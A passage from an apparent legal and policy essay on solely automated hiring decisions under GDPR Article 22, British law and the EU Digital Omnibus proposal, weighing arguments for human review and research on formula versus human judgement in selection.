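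Spot checks raise a similar conflict between protecting individuals and improving the system. Suppose 18 of the 900 rejections contain an error that a careful reader would spot, and the manager checks 45 files at random. On average the manager will find about one of the errors, and has roughly a 40 per cent chance of finding none. The ICO considers such checking insufficient, because the files nobody opens have had no human involvement.

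Spot checks are far better at finding a fault that affects everyone, such as unreversed scores, which the employer can then correct for all 1,000 applicants. A person has then changed the outcome even for applicants whose files nobody read. But the correction addresses how the software calculates scores, not whether a particular score is right about the applicant, so it is closer to design work than to review. Spot checks are still worthwhile, but they don't replace the review of each case.

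The hardest case is a manager who reads all 900 files carefully and agrees with the software every time. Bygrave's test is whether someone actively assessed the result, and the ICO similarly asks whether the person considered if it was appropriate. The manager meets both tests if they would have changed a wrong result, even if none turned up. The phrase "actual influence on the result" in the 2018 guidelines can't be taken literally, because this manager would then fail, and reviewers would have to overturn a few correct results just to prove that they were paying attention.

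Real involvement is hard to prove, because 900 careful agreements leave the same list of outcomes as 900 careless ones. The rate of agreement is still some evidence. If a manager would, on reflection, disagree with one rejection in 100, and the cases are independent, the chance of agreeing with all 900 is about 1 in 8,500. If they would disagree with only one in 1,000, the chance is about 41 per cent. Perfect agreement is therefore suspicious unless the software's judgement is extremely close to the manager's own, which is hard to believe of a personality questionnaire with a validity of 0.3.

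A court could look at how long the manager had each file open and whether the reasons given differ between applicants. An employer who wants better evidence could have the manager record a judgement before seeing the score, which would also reduce the tendency to defer to the computer that experiments have found. The employer could also add invented applicants whose scores are deliberately wrong. If the manager catches most of these, agreement with the 900 real results probably reflects careful reading, but if the manager approves them all, the manager is rubber-stamping the scores, however long the files were open.

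## Consent, contract and human review after the decision

In 1992 the European Parliament proposed allowing automated decisions about people who had consented to them, or who had a contract with the decision-maker or a relationship of trust similar to a contract. The European Commission refused. It wrote that an employer and a job-seeker are not on equal terms, so neither consent nor the hope of a contract is a sufficient safeguard.

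The Commission was more accommodating to lenders. A bank could grant loans on an automated score alone. If the score was negative, the bank had to protect the customer's interests, for example by delaying its final decision until someone had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case.

In that example, the computer recommends a refusal and a person studies the case before the bank answers the customer. With later human review, a person reconsiders the case after the bank has refused, usually because the customer has complained.

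### The cost of having to ask

A prohibition protects all 900 rejected applicants, while later review, like a right to object, helps only those who ask for it.

Suppose again that 18 of the 900 rejections contain an error that a careful reader would spot, and that 45 applicants ask for a review. If wrongly rejected applicants are no more likely to ask than the others, the reviewer will see about one of the 18 errors, the same as if the 45 files were chosen at random. If they are three times as likely to ask, the reviewer will see two or three. Later review finds errors efficiently only if applicants can tell that something went wrong, and an email about the high standard of applications doesn't help them do that.

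The review may also come after the employer has filled the 20 posts. The employer could avoid this by sending a provisional rejection and giving her ten days to comment before it becomes final. She would still have to act, but a person would look at her case before the rejection took effect.

An applicant can supply facts that a manager would not find in her file. If her internet connection dropped for three minutes during the number series, for example, the software would not record it and the manager would not know.

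### The contract exception and the satisfied candidate

The 1995 Directive had no exception for consent. Article 15(2) kept the two exceptions from the 1992 draft, for decisions authorised by law and for decisions about a contract. Under the contract exception, an applicant who did not get what she asked for still had to be given suitable safeguards, such as arrangements allowing her to put her point of view.

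Bygrave presumes that under these arrangements the people formally responsible must receive the applicant's view and take it into account before making any final decision. On his reading, the Directive kept the same order as the flesh-and-blood study, so the applicant with 70 points could argue her case while an interview was still possible.

He objects to the other half of the exception, which treats anyone who gets the contract as satisfied. In one of his examples, a customer asks an automated service about a loan and is pleased with the offer. The program ignored some of her circumstances, which would have qualified her for a bigger loan on better terms. She doesn't complain because she doesn't know this. A hired candidate is in the same position if the test failed to show that she was suited to a better post.

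This part of the objection is convincing. A rejected applicant at least knows that the decision went against her, while a hired candidate has no reason to ask whether a better post was overlooked. A recruiter might also have overlooked it, but could notice a qualification that nobody told the software to look for. And the exception saves the employer very little time, since a manager who spent five minutes on each of the 20 successful candidates would finish in under two hours.

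Bygrave is also troubled that testing can be demeaning. If the hired candidate found it so, human judgement helps only if she objected to being assessed by a machine alone. Having a manager read the answers would not make intrusive questions less intrusive.

The GDPR no longer distinguishes between satisfied and disappointed applicants. Under Article 22(2)(a), the contract exception applies only if the automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract, and Article 22(3) then requires safeguards whatever the outcome. A hired candidate can therefore probably ask for human intervention too, since a contract of employment has legal effects, though few will want to do so when starting a job.

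### Consent returns

The GDPR also added an exception for explicit consent, a ground the European Commission had rejected in 1992. The definition of consent still reflects the Commission's objection, because it requires people to consent freely, and the preamble warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides. Job applicants have little choice about consenting if they must tick a box to be considered.

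Consent could work if refusing it did not disadvantage applicants. The employer might let applicants choose between the software and a recruiter, and judge both groups by the same standard. Some would sensibly prefer the software, perhaps because it gives results overnight or they distrust interviewers. But the employer would need enough recruiters for everyone who refused, and applicants would have to believe that refusing would not count against them. An employer that could meet these conditions would have little need for the exception.

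The remaining exception, for decisions that EU or national law authorises, depends on each country's legislation. For most employers, the practical question is therefore whether automation is necessary for the contract.

### When is automation necessary?

In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities considered a popular employer that advertises a post and receives tens of thousands of applications. They accepted that it may be impossible in practice to find suitable candidates without first using software to remove irrelevant applications, and that a solely automated shortlist may then be necessary. They also said that, in general, automation is not necessary if the employer could achieve the same goal by effective means that intrude less on people's privacy.

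The wording of the exception is hard to apply to rejected candidates, because it concerns a contract between the employer and the person the decision is about, and rejecting someone is never necessary for making a contract with her. The authorities avoided this problem by considering the purpose of the whole selection process, which is to find people to hire. That seems right, because a literal reading would limit the exception to successful candidates, who need human judgement least.

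At five minutes each, 30,000 applications would take one person 2,500 hours to review, well over a year of full-time work. If the employer has 20 posts to fill, that is 125 hours per post. The employer with 1,000 applicants for the same number of posts would need only about four hours per post. Under the authorities' approach, the first employer has a serious argument and the second probably doesn't.

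Employers also influence how many people apply. An employer that accepts applications at a single click and then argues that their volume makes automated decisions necessary is partly responsible for that volume. But limiting applications can also be unfair. Closing the advertisement after the first 1,000, for example, would exclude everyone who saw it a day late, regardless of merit.

Even for the first employer, the authorities' example covers only removing irrelevant applications. If 5,000 of the 30,000 applicants have the right qualifications, the example does not cover ranking those 5,000 by personality, and the employer would have to show separately why software must do it alone.

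### What a proper review involves

When an employer relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the applicant at least the rights to obtain human intervention from the controller, to express her point of view, and to contest the decision. Other articles require the employer to tell applicants that it takes solely automated decisions, and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

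Under the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer needs the same authority and competence as someone who judges the case before the decision is made, and must also consider anything the applicant has added. A helpdesk at the test publisher that can only confirm the score would not meet these requirements.

Suppose the applicant with 70 points writes in about her lost connection. A reviewer who only checks the arithmetic repeats the computer's work. A proper reviewer would consider whether her ability score can be trusted, and the obvious remedy is to let her take the number series again. If she then does well enough, the employer can interview her as well as the other 100 applicants.

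Bygrave, writing about the Directive, explains that a successful objection only obliges the organisation to review critically the criteria behind the decision. The organisation need not change them or add others, and the applicant has no right to a different outcome. If she argues that conscientiousness should count for less, the employer may disagree after considering the point.

### The right to an explanation

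In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how much a company must explain about an automated assessment of a person. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated that the customer was not creditworthy enough. The agency resisted explaining the assessment, citing trade secrets.

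The Court held that the customer had a real right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and of the result it produced. The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not use either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. It linked the right to an explanation to Article 22(3), since people can hardly contest a decision they don't understand.

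A rejected candidate could ask the employer for the same. The employer could usefully give the applicant with 70 points her two percentiles, the weights of 60 and 40 per cent, and the lowest score that led to an interview. It could add that an ability score at the 82nd percentile instead of the 80th, or a conscientiousness score at the 58th instead of the 55th, would have raised her total to 71.2 and got her an interview. She would then know that losing three minutes could easily have changed the outcome.

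She might not get everything, because the answer key is valuable to the publisher and releasing it would spoil the test for later applicants, and the other candidates' results are their own personal data. If a company relies on such interests to withhold information, the Court requires it to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

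An employer has to understand a score before it can explain it. Bygrave drew this conclusion from the Directive in 2000, and thought that organisations would have to document at least which categories of data they use and what role each plays in the decision. An employer that buys a secret "fit score" and cannot get this information from the publisher should not use the score to reject people automatically.

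On the narrower reading of the GDPR, only people subject to solely automated decisions have a right to an explanation, so an applicant may have a stronger claim to reasons when a computer alone rejects her than when a manager does. If a manager spends five minutes on her application and then turns her down, she can still ask for her data, but she may have no right under the GDPR to an explanation of the manager's decision.

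### Britain permits automation with safeguards

Until February 2026, British law had the same general rule and three exceptions as the GDPR. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may now take significant decisions by software alone without relying on any of those exceptions. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data, which for employers will usually be their own legitimate interests.

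In return, the organisation must provide four safeguards. It must inform people of the decisions it has taken about them, and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Everyone receives the information, but applicants get the other three only if they ask.

The old restriction remains, in a similar form, for decisions based even partly on sensitive data such as health, ethnic origin or religion. Such decisions need explicit consent, or a reason of substantial public interest combined with a contract or a law. Ordinary personality scores are not sensitive data in this sense. But a questionnaire that asks about past depression collects health data, and an employer who counts those answers towards the total score would be subject to the stricter rule.

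There is a good case for the reform. In its study of recruitment, the ICO found employers paying managers to glance at rejections that the software had in effect already made. A twelve-second glance from a manager does little for the applicant. If the employer openly automates the rejection and spends the same money on a careful review for the 45 people who ask, those 45 are much better off, and everyone else gets an answer sooner.

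The other 855 have still lost some protection, though it was often weak in practice. A person would have properly read some of their cases, and if they do not know about an error, nobody will now notice it. Employers and applicants are as unequal as they were in 1992, yet employers no longer need even the consent that the European Commission thought inadequate. Ministers can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect, so the government can change which decisions the rules cover without a new Act.

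The reform would be easier to defend if employers told applicants why they failed and kept places open while reviews were pending. The Act requires employers to provide information, but not to wait for a review before filling the place. British courts may take the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment into account, but it does not bind them.

### The European Commission's proposal of 2025

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify several EU laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) sets out the wording, under which a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only if one of the three existing exceptions applies. The article would no longer begin with a person's right.

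This changes the tone more than the law, because the Court of Justice had already interpreted the article in *SCHUFA* as a prohibition with exceptions, and forbidding something except in three cases is equivalent to allowing it only in those three. The main legal change was to the contract exception, which would apply even if a person could have taken the decision instead.

The Commission's stated reason was legal certainty, and its concern was reasonable. Given enough time and staff, a person could make almost any hiring decision, so if "necessary" meant that only a computer could do it, the exception would never apply. But the test in the 2018 guidelines, whether human sifting is practicable, was already a middle course. The proposal would remove that test. An employer would have to use the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but would not have to compare any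 of them with a person reading the applications.

*Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, objects that companies could then justify automated decisions more easily wherever a contract is involved. A small employer with 15 applicants, for example, could read every application in an afternoon but might still claim that automation was necessary.

The next table compares the three sets of rules, assuming that software rejects applicants with no human involved in the decision and that the employer provides the required safeguards. The entries are interpretations and exclude consent, which is seldom valid in recruitment.

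| Case | GDPR today | Commission's proposal, 2025 | British law since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 applicants, first sift for relevance | probably allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 1,000 applicants, ability test | doubtful | probably allowed | allowed |
| 15 applicants, ability test | not allowed | arguable | allowed |
| 1,000 applicants, score partly based on health data | almost never | almost never | almost never |

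### Where the proposal stands

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments negotiate, must both agree to the proposal. In February 2026 Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, circulated a draft that deleted the proposed change to Article 22. EDRi welcomed the deletion and urged negotiators not to reopen the question.

They reopened it within three months. The Cypriot draft of May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again amends Article 22, but this time it restores the "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision, with the three exceptions. It also repeats the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that recital 38, which explains Article 22, now also mentioned the right.

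The same recital seems to keep the Commission's central idea, that an employer may automate a decision even if a person could have taken it. It matters a great deal whether the article itself also includes this idea. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explains, in a general criticism of the Council's drafts, that recitals can influence how courts interpret a law but do not bind as its articles do. A court considering the case of the employer with 1,000 applicants could still treat the recital as a reason to accept that automation was necessary.

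The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They may have altered the May wording before then. Parliament still had no position four days later, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Citing the news site netzpolitik.org, Cornelißen (2026) expects Parliament's position in February 2027 and notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that any line may change before the two sides agree. Until they do, Article 22 applies as it has since 2018.

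The package's changes to the right of access could affect rejected applicants just as much. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse a request for access to personal data if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. An employer might have used this ground against an applicant who wanted her scores to prepare a discrimination claim. The Council's drafts of February and May are narrower, because the organisation would have to demonstrate an abusive intention. EDRi would prefer no change. Failing that, it wants the law to state that a request is not abusive merely because it is broad or exploratory, since people outside an organisation seldom know exactly what to ask for.

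## Arguments for a human decision, and objections

Lawmakers have kept the human-judgement requirement for almost fifty years, but their reasons for it have varied, and each reason has critics. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, finds no general justification for such a right against the state. He prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the right has failed, whether its purpose was to make decisions accurate or to protect people's dignity.

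### The same list from two employers

Some arguments for requiring a human decision concern outcomes, because software might reject suitable applicants. Others concern how applicants are treated, because it might be wrong to let software reject even unsuitable ones. A thought experiment helps to separate these two kinds of argument.

Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to two employers. At the first, software rejects 900 and nobody looks at the results. At the second, managers read every application and reject the same 900, including those rejected by mistake. Both employers reject the applicant with 70 points.

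If she has a complaint against the first employer but not the second, it must be about how the first employer treated her, not about the quality of the software's choice. Someone who sees no difference between the employers cares only about outcomes, and should be willing to give up human judgement wherever software selects at least as well as people do.

In practice, two equally accurate methods would misjudge different people. If many employers buy the same test, an applicant whom it underrates will fail with all of them, while ten managers would probably not all underrate her. This is a reason to worry about automation even if software is as accurate as people. But it is a stronger argument for variety than for human judgement, since ten different tests would also help.

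In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that in a structurally unjust society, algorithmic systems "left to their own devices" cannot meet a necessary condition of procedural justice. If they are right, the first employer may have wronged the applicant in how it treated them, even though its list was no worse. The second employer avoids this objection only if its managers meet that condition, and reading the applications does not guarantee that they do.

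### Catching mistakes

The simplest argument for human review is about errors:

1. Software will wrongly reject some applicants.
2. A person who reviews the rejections will notice some of these mistakes.
3. The reviewer will make fewer new mistakes than they correct.
4. Therefore a person should review every rejection.

Huq discusses a case that makes the argument for a human decision persuasive. An Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq does not deny that this was troubling, but he thinks such stories are misleading because they leave out the cases in which a reviewer overturns a correct result. He sees no reason to assume that these are rare.

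Suppose again that 18 of the 900 rejections are mistakes. A manager reviews them all and does well, correcting 12. But the manager also wrongly overturns 2 per cent of the other 882 rejections, perhaps swayed by charming application letters. That adds about 18 new mistakes, so the employer ends up with about 24 instead of 18. The new mistakes are less serious for the applicants concerned, who gain an undeserved interview, but each one takes up the employer's time and may deprive a better applicant of her place.

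The argument therefore depends on how well real reviewers perform, which only experiments can show. The applicant in the case of the two employers cannot base a complaint on it, because the managers there made exactly the same mistakes as the software.

### A rule that does not fit the applicant

Another argument is that general rules do not fit everyone:

1. A test score rests on generalisations about people who gave similar answers.
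2. Every such generalisation is false of some people.
3. Only a person who considers the whole case can tell that it is false of a particular applicant.
4. An employer owes each applicant an assessment on her own merits.
5. Therefore a person should consider each applicant before the employer rejects her.

The employer's duty here is what *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) calls "individual justice", which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide individual justice.

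Suppose the applicant with 70 points gave a 4 to "I often leave jobs half done". On her hospital ward, the day shift takes over the night shift's unfinished work, so her answer was true and not a sign of carelessness. The software reversed it to a 2, which lowered her conscientiousness score, perhaps by enough to keep her from getting the interview.

Huq objects that people generalise too. A recruiter who accepts her explanation relies on general beliefs about hospitals and about which applicants tell the truth. Software can also use facts about individuals if someone supplies them. For example, the employer could add a question about shift work and score the answers differently. Huq thinks this is the right response when a system ignores something relevant, because correcting one case at a time leaves the faulty system in place. The new question would help every shift worker who applies,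 including those whose files a tired recruiter would have misread.

This is a good answer for shift work, but only after someone has noticed the problem. The next applicant's odd answer may have a different cause that nobody has thought of. Reading files is one way to find such causes, although reading a sample of them might be enough to improve the test.

Huq also uses an example from philosophy to explain what the score may lack. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past sees that it is blue. Both are right, but if the screen had been another colour, only the friend would have noticed. The applicant's score is like the owner's belief, because it would be the same whether she abandons her work or hands it over properly. A recruiter who telephoned the ward would be like the friend.

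Huq accepts that this difference can matter when the state holds people responsible for something they did, because penalties based on statistics do not deter. He sees no obvious objection to using statistical evidence for predictions, and selecting staff is mostly prediction. Even if an applicant could insist on the better kind of evidence, a manager who reads her answers without speaking to her does not have it either. The argument therefore supports talking to her, or to someone who knows her, more than having a person read her file.

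Binns points out that uneven use of human judgement may itself create inequities. Suppose a second applicant also has 70 points and works nights, but his file goes to a manager who has never worked shifts, and he is refused the interview that the first applicant was given. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, found this kind of inconsistency among American magistrate judges. They trained a separate model on each judge's decisions and compared the outcomes of similar cases. In some cases the judges differed substantially, so similar defendants were treated unequally.

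The second applicant is no worse off than if the software had rejected them both, so his complaint is about unequal treatment. The person in 100th place is worse off if the employer holds exactly 100 interviews, because the exception pushes her out. The employer can avoid that by holding 101. Unequal treatment is harder to avoid, though managers could at least write down their exceptions and check whether anyone else qualifies for them.

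### Taking part in the decision

The European Commission's reason in 1990 was about influence:

1. People have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them.
2. If an employer decides solely on an applicant's "data shadow", she cannot influence the decision.
3. She could influence a human decision-maker.
4. Therefore a person should take part in the decision.

Bygrave interprets the Commission's comments as expressing a related fear that data about a person, though often misleading, might come to have more authority than the person.

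The rejected applicant had some influence, since the answers were her own. But the employer had chosen the statements and the five possible replies, which left her no way to mention the ward. A manager working from the same answers would have had no more information than the software. In 1990 software could do little with an explanation in ordinary words, so leaving the decision to a computer usually meant that nobody would take the explanation into account. That connection is much weaker now that a language model can read a letter in which she explains her answer, or ask her about it.

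Applicants try to influence software by guessing what it looks for. PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026) describes a field study in which researchers advertised for an event planner on a freelancing website. They told half the applicants that a person would review their application and the other half that a machine would verify their skills. Those who expected the machine described themselves as much more analytical. People also adapt to human interviewers, but they can watch an interviewer's face and adjust.

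Huq doubts that taking part in a decision has much value when it does not change the result. He considers whether American law protects such participation elsewhere. Criminal defendants may represent themselves, but most use the same constitutional right to choose a lawyer, and Huq concludes that the right mainly protects the choice of who speaks for them. A defendant without legal training may also find a courtroom as baffling as an algorithm. Job applicants are in an even weaker position, because employers generally do not have to give them a hearing.

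The second employer in the thought experiment gave the applicant no more say than the first. Its managers read what she had sent and decided without consulting her. So if participation is what matters, she has the same complaint against both employers. To avoid it, an employer would have had to let her comment before rejecting her.

### Taking responsibility

In 1992 the Commission gave a different reason, which Bygrave also quotes. The result of increasingly sophisticated software has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and so abdicate responsibility. As an argument for the rule, this becomes:

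1. A computer's result looks objective and hard to dispute.
2. People who have to decide may therefore follow it without taking responsibility themselves.
3. Someone ought to take responsibility for rejecting an applicant.
4. Therefore the computer's result must not settle the matter.

However, the Commission was describing a decision in which a person takes part. When software emails the rejections overnight, no manager sees the result, so none can be swayed by it. The danger arises when a manager has the scores, and the rule encourages that arrangement. If the Commission was right about how people react to computers, requiring a person's approval may produce little except rubber-stamping.

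AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) gives an example from Nevada, where a planned AI tool would read hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim for unemployment benefits. The stated aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. At least one human referee would review each recommendation. A referee who agreed would sign the decision, while one who disagreed would revise the document, and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. Referees would have the authority to disagree, but doing so would take more work than signing and would invite questions.

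The human decision-maker may also end up with the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them, and describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that the title compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest to an automated system protects the technology by taking the blame.

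In recruitment, this person could be the manager with 29 seconds for each application. If the questionnaire turns out to disadvantage disabled applicants, the publisher can reply that it only supplied scores, and the employer can reply that a trained manager approved every rejection. Both replies may fail in court, but they direct attention to the manager, who could do least about the questionnaire. Ben Green (2021), who is not the Green who worked on the APA's guidelines, similarly objects that laws requiring human oversight of government algorithms let vendors and agencies shirk accountability. He would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before a democratic body approves it. The nearest equivalent to such a body in a private firm might be the works council, which in 1975 the French commission wanted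 employers to consult.

Responsibility does not obviously require someone to read every file. A personnel director who chose the weights and the cut-off can explain, defend and change them, but cannot claim to have considered the applicant with 70 points. A manager at the second employer can claim this and could tell her why she failed, though that explanation may be less reliable than it sounds. Huq notes that people often cannot explain how they reached a conclusion, and that other people's minds are as much black boxes as machine-learning systems are.

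One could still argue that an employer owes the applicant a decision by someone who has thought about her, however poorly that person can explain it. The French commission probably meant something like this by its charge of abdication. This argument would distinguish the two employers, but it is more about respect than about who is responsible for mistakes.

### Being judged by a machine

Bygrave mentions alienation and human dignity among the concerns behind the Directive, and suggests that being judged by a machine may be an insult in itself. He does not set out the argument in steps, but it could go like this:

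1. Judging someone's character or prospects properly requires an understanding of what the judgement means for them.
2. Software has no such understanding.
3. An employer that leaves the judgement to software therefore treats the applicant as a thing to be sorted.
4. Treating a person in this way wrongs them, even if the result is correct.
5. Therefore an employer should not let software alone reject her.

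In 1976, before the European drafts, the American computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should not give certain tasks to computers, even if computers could be made to do them. Solove and Matsumi (2023) similarly argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This is their reply to those who defend automation by pointing to human failings, since a comparison of error rates leaves these considerations out.

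Huq thinks the word "dignity" is useful only as part of a fuller moral theory. He also questions whether a human decision-maker shows people more respect than a machine does. Someone who goes before an official may have their flaws aired in front of a powerful stranger, who may rank them in a moment or dislike them. A machine is impersonal and does not look down on anyone. The French applicant whose only feedback was a humiliating telephone call had dealt with people throughout.

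Her case shows that human judgement is not enough for dignity, though it may still be necessary. Defenders of the argument can say that the recruitment firm wronged her in one way and that software would have wronged her in another, but they then have to explain what respect the second employer showed that the first did not. If its managers thought about each person, defenders can point to that. If the managers spent 12 seconds on each, they decided, as the software did, without understanding what a rejection would mean to her.

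Of the arguments for a human decision, this one most clearly holds even if computers are as accurate as people, but it is also the hardest to test. Huq suspects that the wish for a human to decide may be little more than an aesthetic preference, and that what seems dehumanising today will seem ordinary to the next generation. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on his article in The Regulatory Review, likewise says that public preferences for human decisions may fade in time. But people can get used to treatment that wrongs them, so a change in attitudes would not by itself refute the argument.

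### What applicants think

Attitudes do matter for Bygrave's legal version, which depends on whether many other people would find the reaction reasonable. Recent research gives this version mixed support.

In the largest experiment, researchers randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two, according to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*. Jabarian, one of the researchers, said in Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone* that nearly 80 per cent of those offered the choice took the AI. Many applicants, especially women, said afterwards that they felt less judged and less anxious with the AI.

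So many people would hardly have chosen the AI if dealing with a machine were plainly degrading. But the AI only asked the questions, and human recruiters decided whom to hire. An applicant may be glad to talk to a machine because a person will judge what she said. The people in this group also had a choice, which most rejected applicants do not have.

In a smaller experiment that more closely resembled automated rejection, Piercy and Baumler had nearly 250 people complete a mock online application for a role they wanted, after which they were accepted or rejected. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* reports that the researchers advise managers not to tell applicants that AI is unbiased, because applicants will not believe it and may resent it. No real job was at stake, so the participants may have reacted more mildly than actual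 applicants would.

Explanations may do more than assurances to make a decision seem fair. *Rejected by an AI?* (2025), a study from the University of Graz, compares how fair applicants find decisions by AI and by people. It notes an aversion to AI in selection, but also that applicants may see the process as fairer if they receive an explanation. The kind of explanation probably matters too. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), by Binns and colleagues, participants judged decisions less just when the explanation pointed to similar earlier cases than when it showed which changes would have altered the result. One participant thought the person in an example was the victim of a computer that had to generalise from somebody else.

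That participant was complaining about generalisation, and the individual-case argument is also an objection to generalisation. An applicant could equally make this complaint about a manager who turns her down because the last person from her school was unreliable.

### A right to contest instead

If applicants mainly want to understand a decision and respond to it, other rights might serve them better than a manager's signature. In the later *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, Bygrave argues that people are entitled to understand their surroundings and their place in them reasonably well. He bases this entitlement, which he calls "cognitive sovereignty", on human dignity, because people's sense of who they are depends on such knowledge. He uses it to justify demanding explanations of automated decisions, but acknowledges that people make opaque decisions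 too, and mentions the cronyism that decides which French families get places in public childcare. A claim to understand decisions about oneself should therefore apply to both employers in the thought experiment.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on the procedural protections of American due process, in addition to rules for whole systems. Adams-Prassl would also go beyond having a person "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, by involving people before, after and above the loop. In recruitment, staff representatives might discuss the cut-off before anyone applies, a person might hear complaints afterwards, and an auditor might check the overall results.

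Huq is sceptical of appeals too. He expects wealth, knowledge and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case, and doubts that a reviewer can tell honest appeals from dishonest ones. But appeals work much better when they produce new evidence than when they rest on the applicant's word alone. Suppose 45 rejected applicants write that their internet connection failed during the number series, and this is true of only five. A reviewer who has only the letters will mostly be guessing, but the employer can let all 45 take the series again. Apart from luck and a little practice, those who made up the story should do about as well as before, so the second test should separate most of the honest appeals from the dishonest ones.

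A retest would not help the applicant whose ward hands over its work, because her answers would be the same. She would have to explain them, and she may not know that they need explaining. An employer could deal with this by asking every applicant, before it rejects anyone, whether any of their answers needs a comment, and having a person read the comments. If 100 of the 900 wrote something, a manager could spend five minutes on each in a little over eight hours, about the time it would take to glance at all 900. The other 800 would still be judged only by a machine, so this would not satisfy anyone who thinks that is an injury in itself.

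## Whether human judgement selects better than a formula

The case for having a person review rejections depends partly on the factual claim that someone who weighs the scores will choose better candidates than would be chosen on the scores alone. Psychologists have tested this claim for more than eighty years, and most of the results go against it.

### The same information, combined in two ways

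In Neumann and colleagues' (2021) example of mechanical combination, an employer gives equal weight to a test score, a grade and an interview rating, and adds them up. In holistic combination, a person looks at the same three things and forms an overall judgement. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) include discussion with colleagues in this method, so a panel that talks until it agrees is also combining holistically.

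The distinction between human judgement and a formula concerns how the employer combines information, not how it collects it. An interviewer's rating is a human judgement, but a formula can still use it. The employer doesn't need a computer to apply a simple formula, since a clerk can add up three numbers by hand.

Researchers compare the two methods by having a person and a formula predict the same outcome for the same people, then checking which predictions correlate better with what happened. The comparison is fair only if the person has at least the information that the formula uses. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted students' grades from tests, records and interviews. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) reports that the counsellors' predictions correlated 0.69 with the actual grades in a group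 of 89 students, compared with 0.70 for the formula. In another group of 73 students, the correlations were 0.35 for the counsellors and 0.45 for the formula.

### From Meehl's book to the hiring studies

The American psychologist Paul Meehl made the question famous with a book in 1954. Only about 20 comparisons of human judgement with a formula existed then, and most favoured the formula or found no difference. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with making the question central to applied psychology and with analysing the clinicians' reasoning even-handedly.

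*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were, on average, about 10 per cent more accurate than people. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies. In a later preface to his book (quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*), Meehl put the number of studies at 136 and wrote that no more than 5 per cent favoured the clinician. That leaves about half in which the two methods did roughly equally well. Even in those cases, the formula is much cheaper for an employer.

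Few of those studies were about jobs. Kuncel and colleagues therefore pooled 25 samples from work and education. The table shows the average correlation between prediction and outcome:

| Outcome | Formula, refined over time | Formula, next group of applicants | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
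| Students' grades | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The formula has two columns because weights calculated from one group partly fit that group's peculiarities, and so predict less well for the next group. In the more cautious column, the formula no longer leads for advancement or for other academic success. For job performance, Kuncel and colleagues describe the formula's advantage as more than 50 per cent, using the figure of 0.44. With 0.40, the advantage is about 43 per cent.

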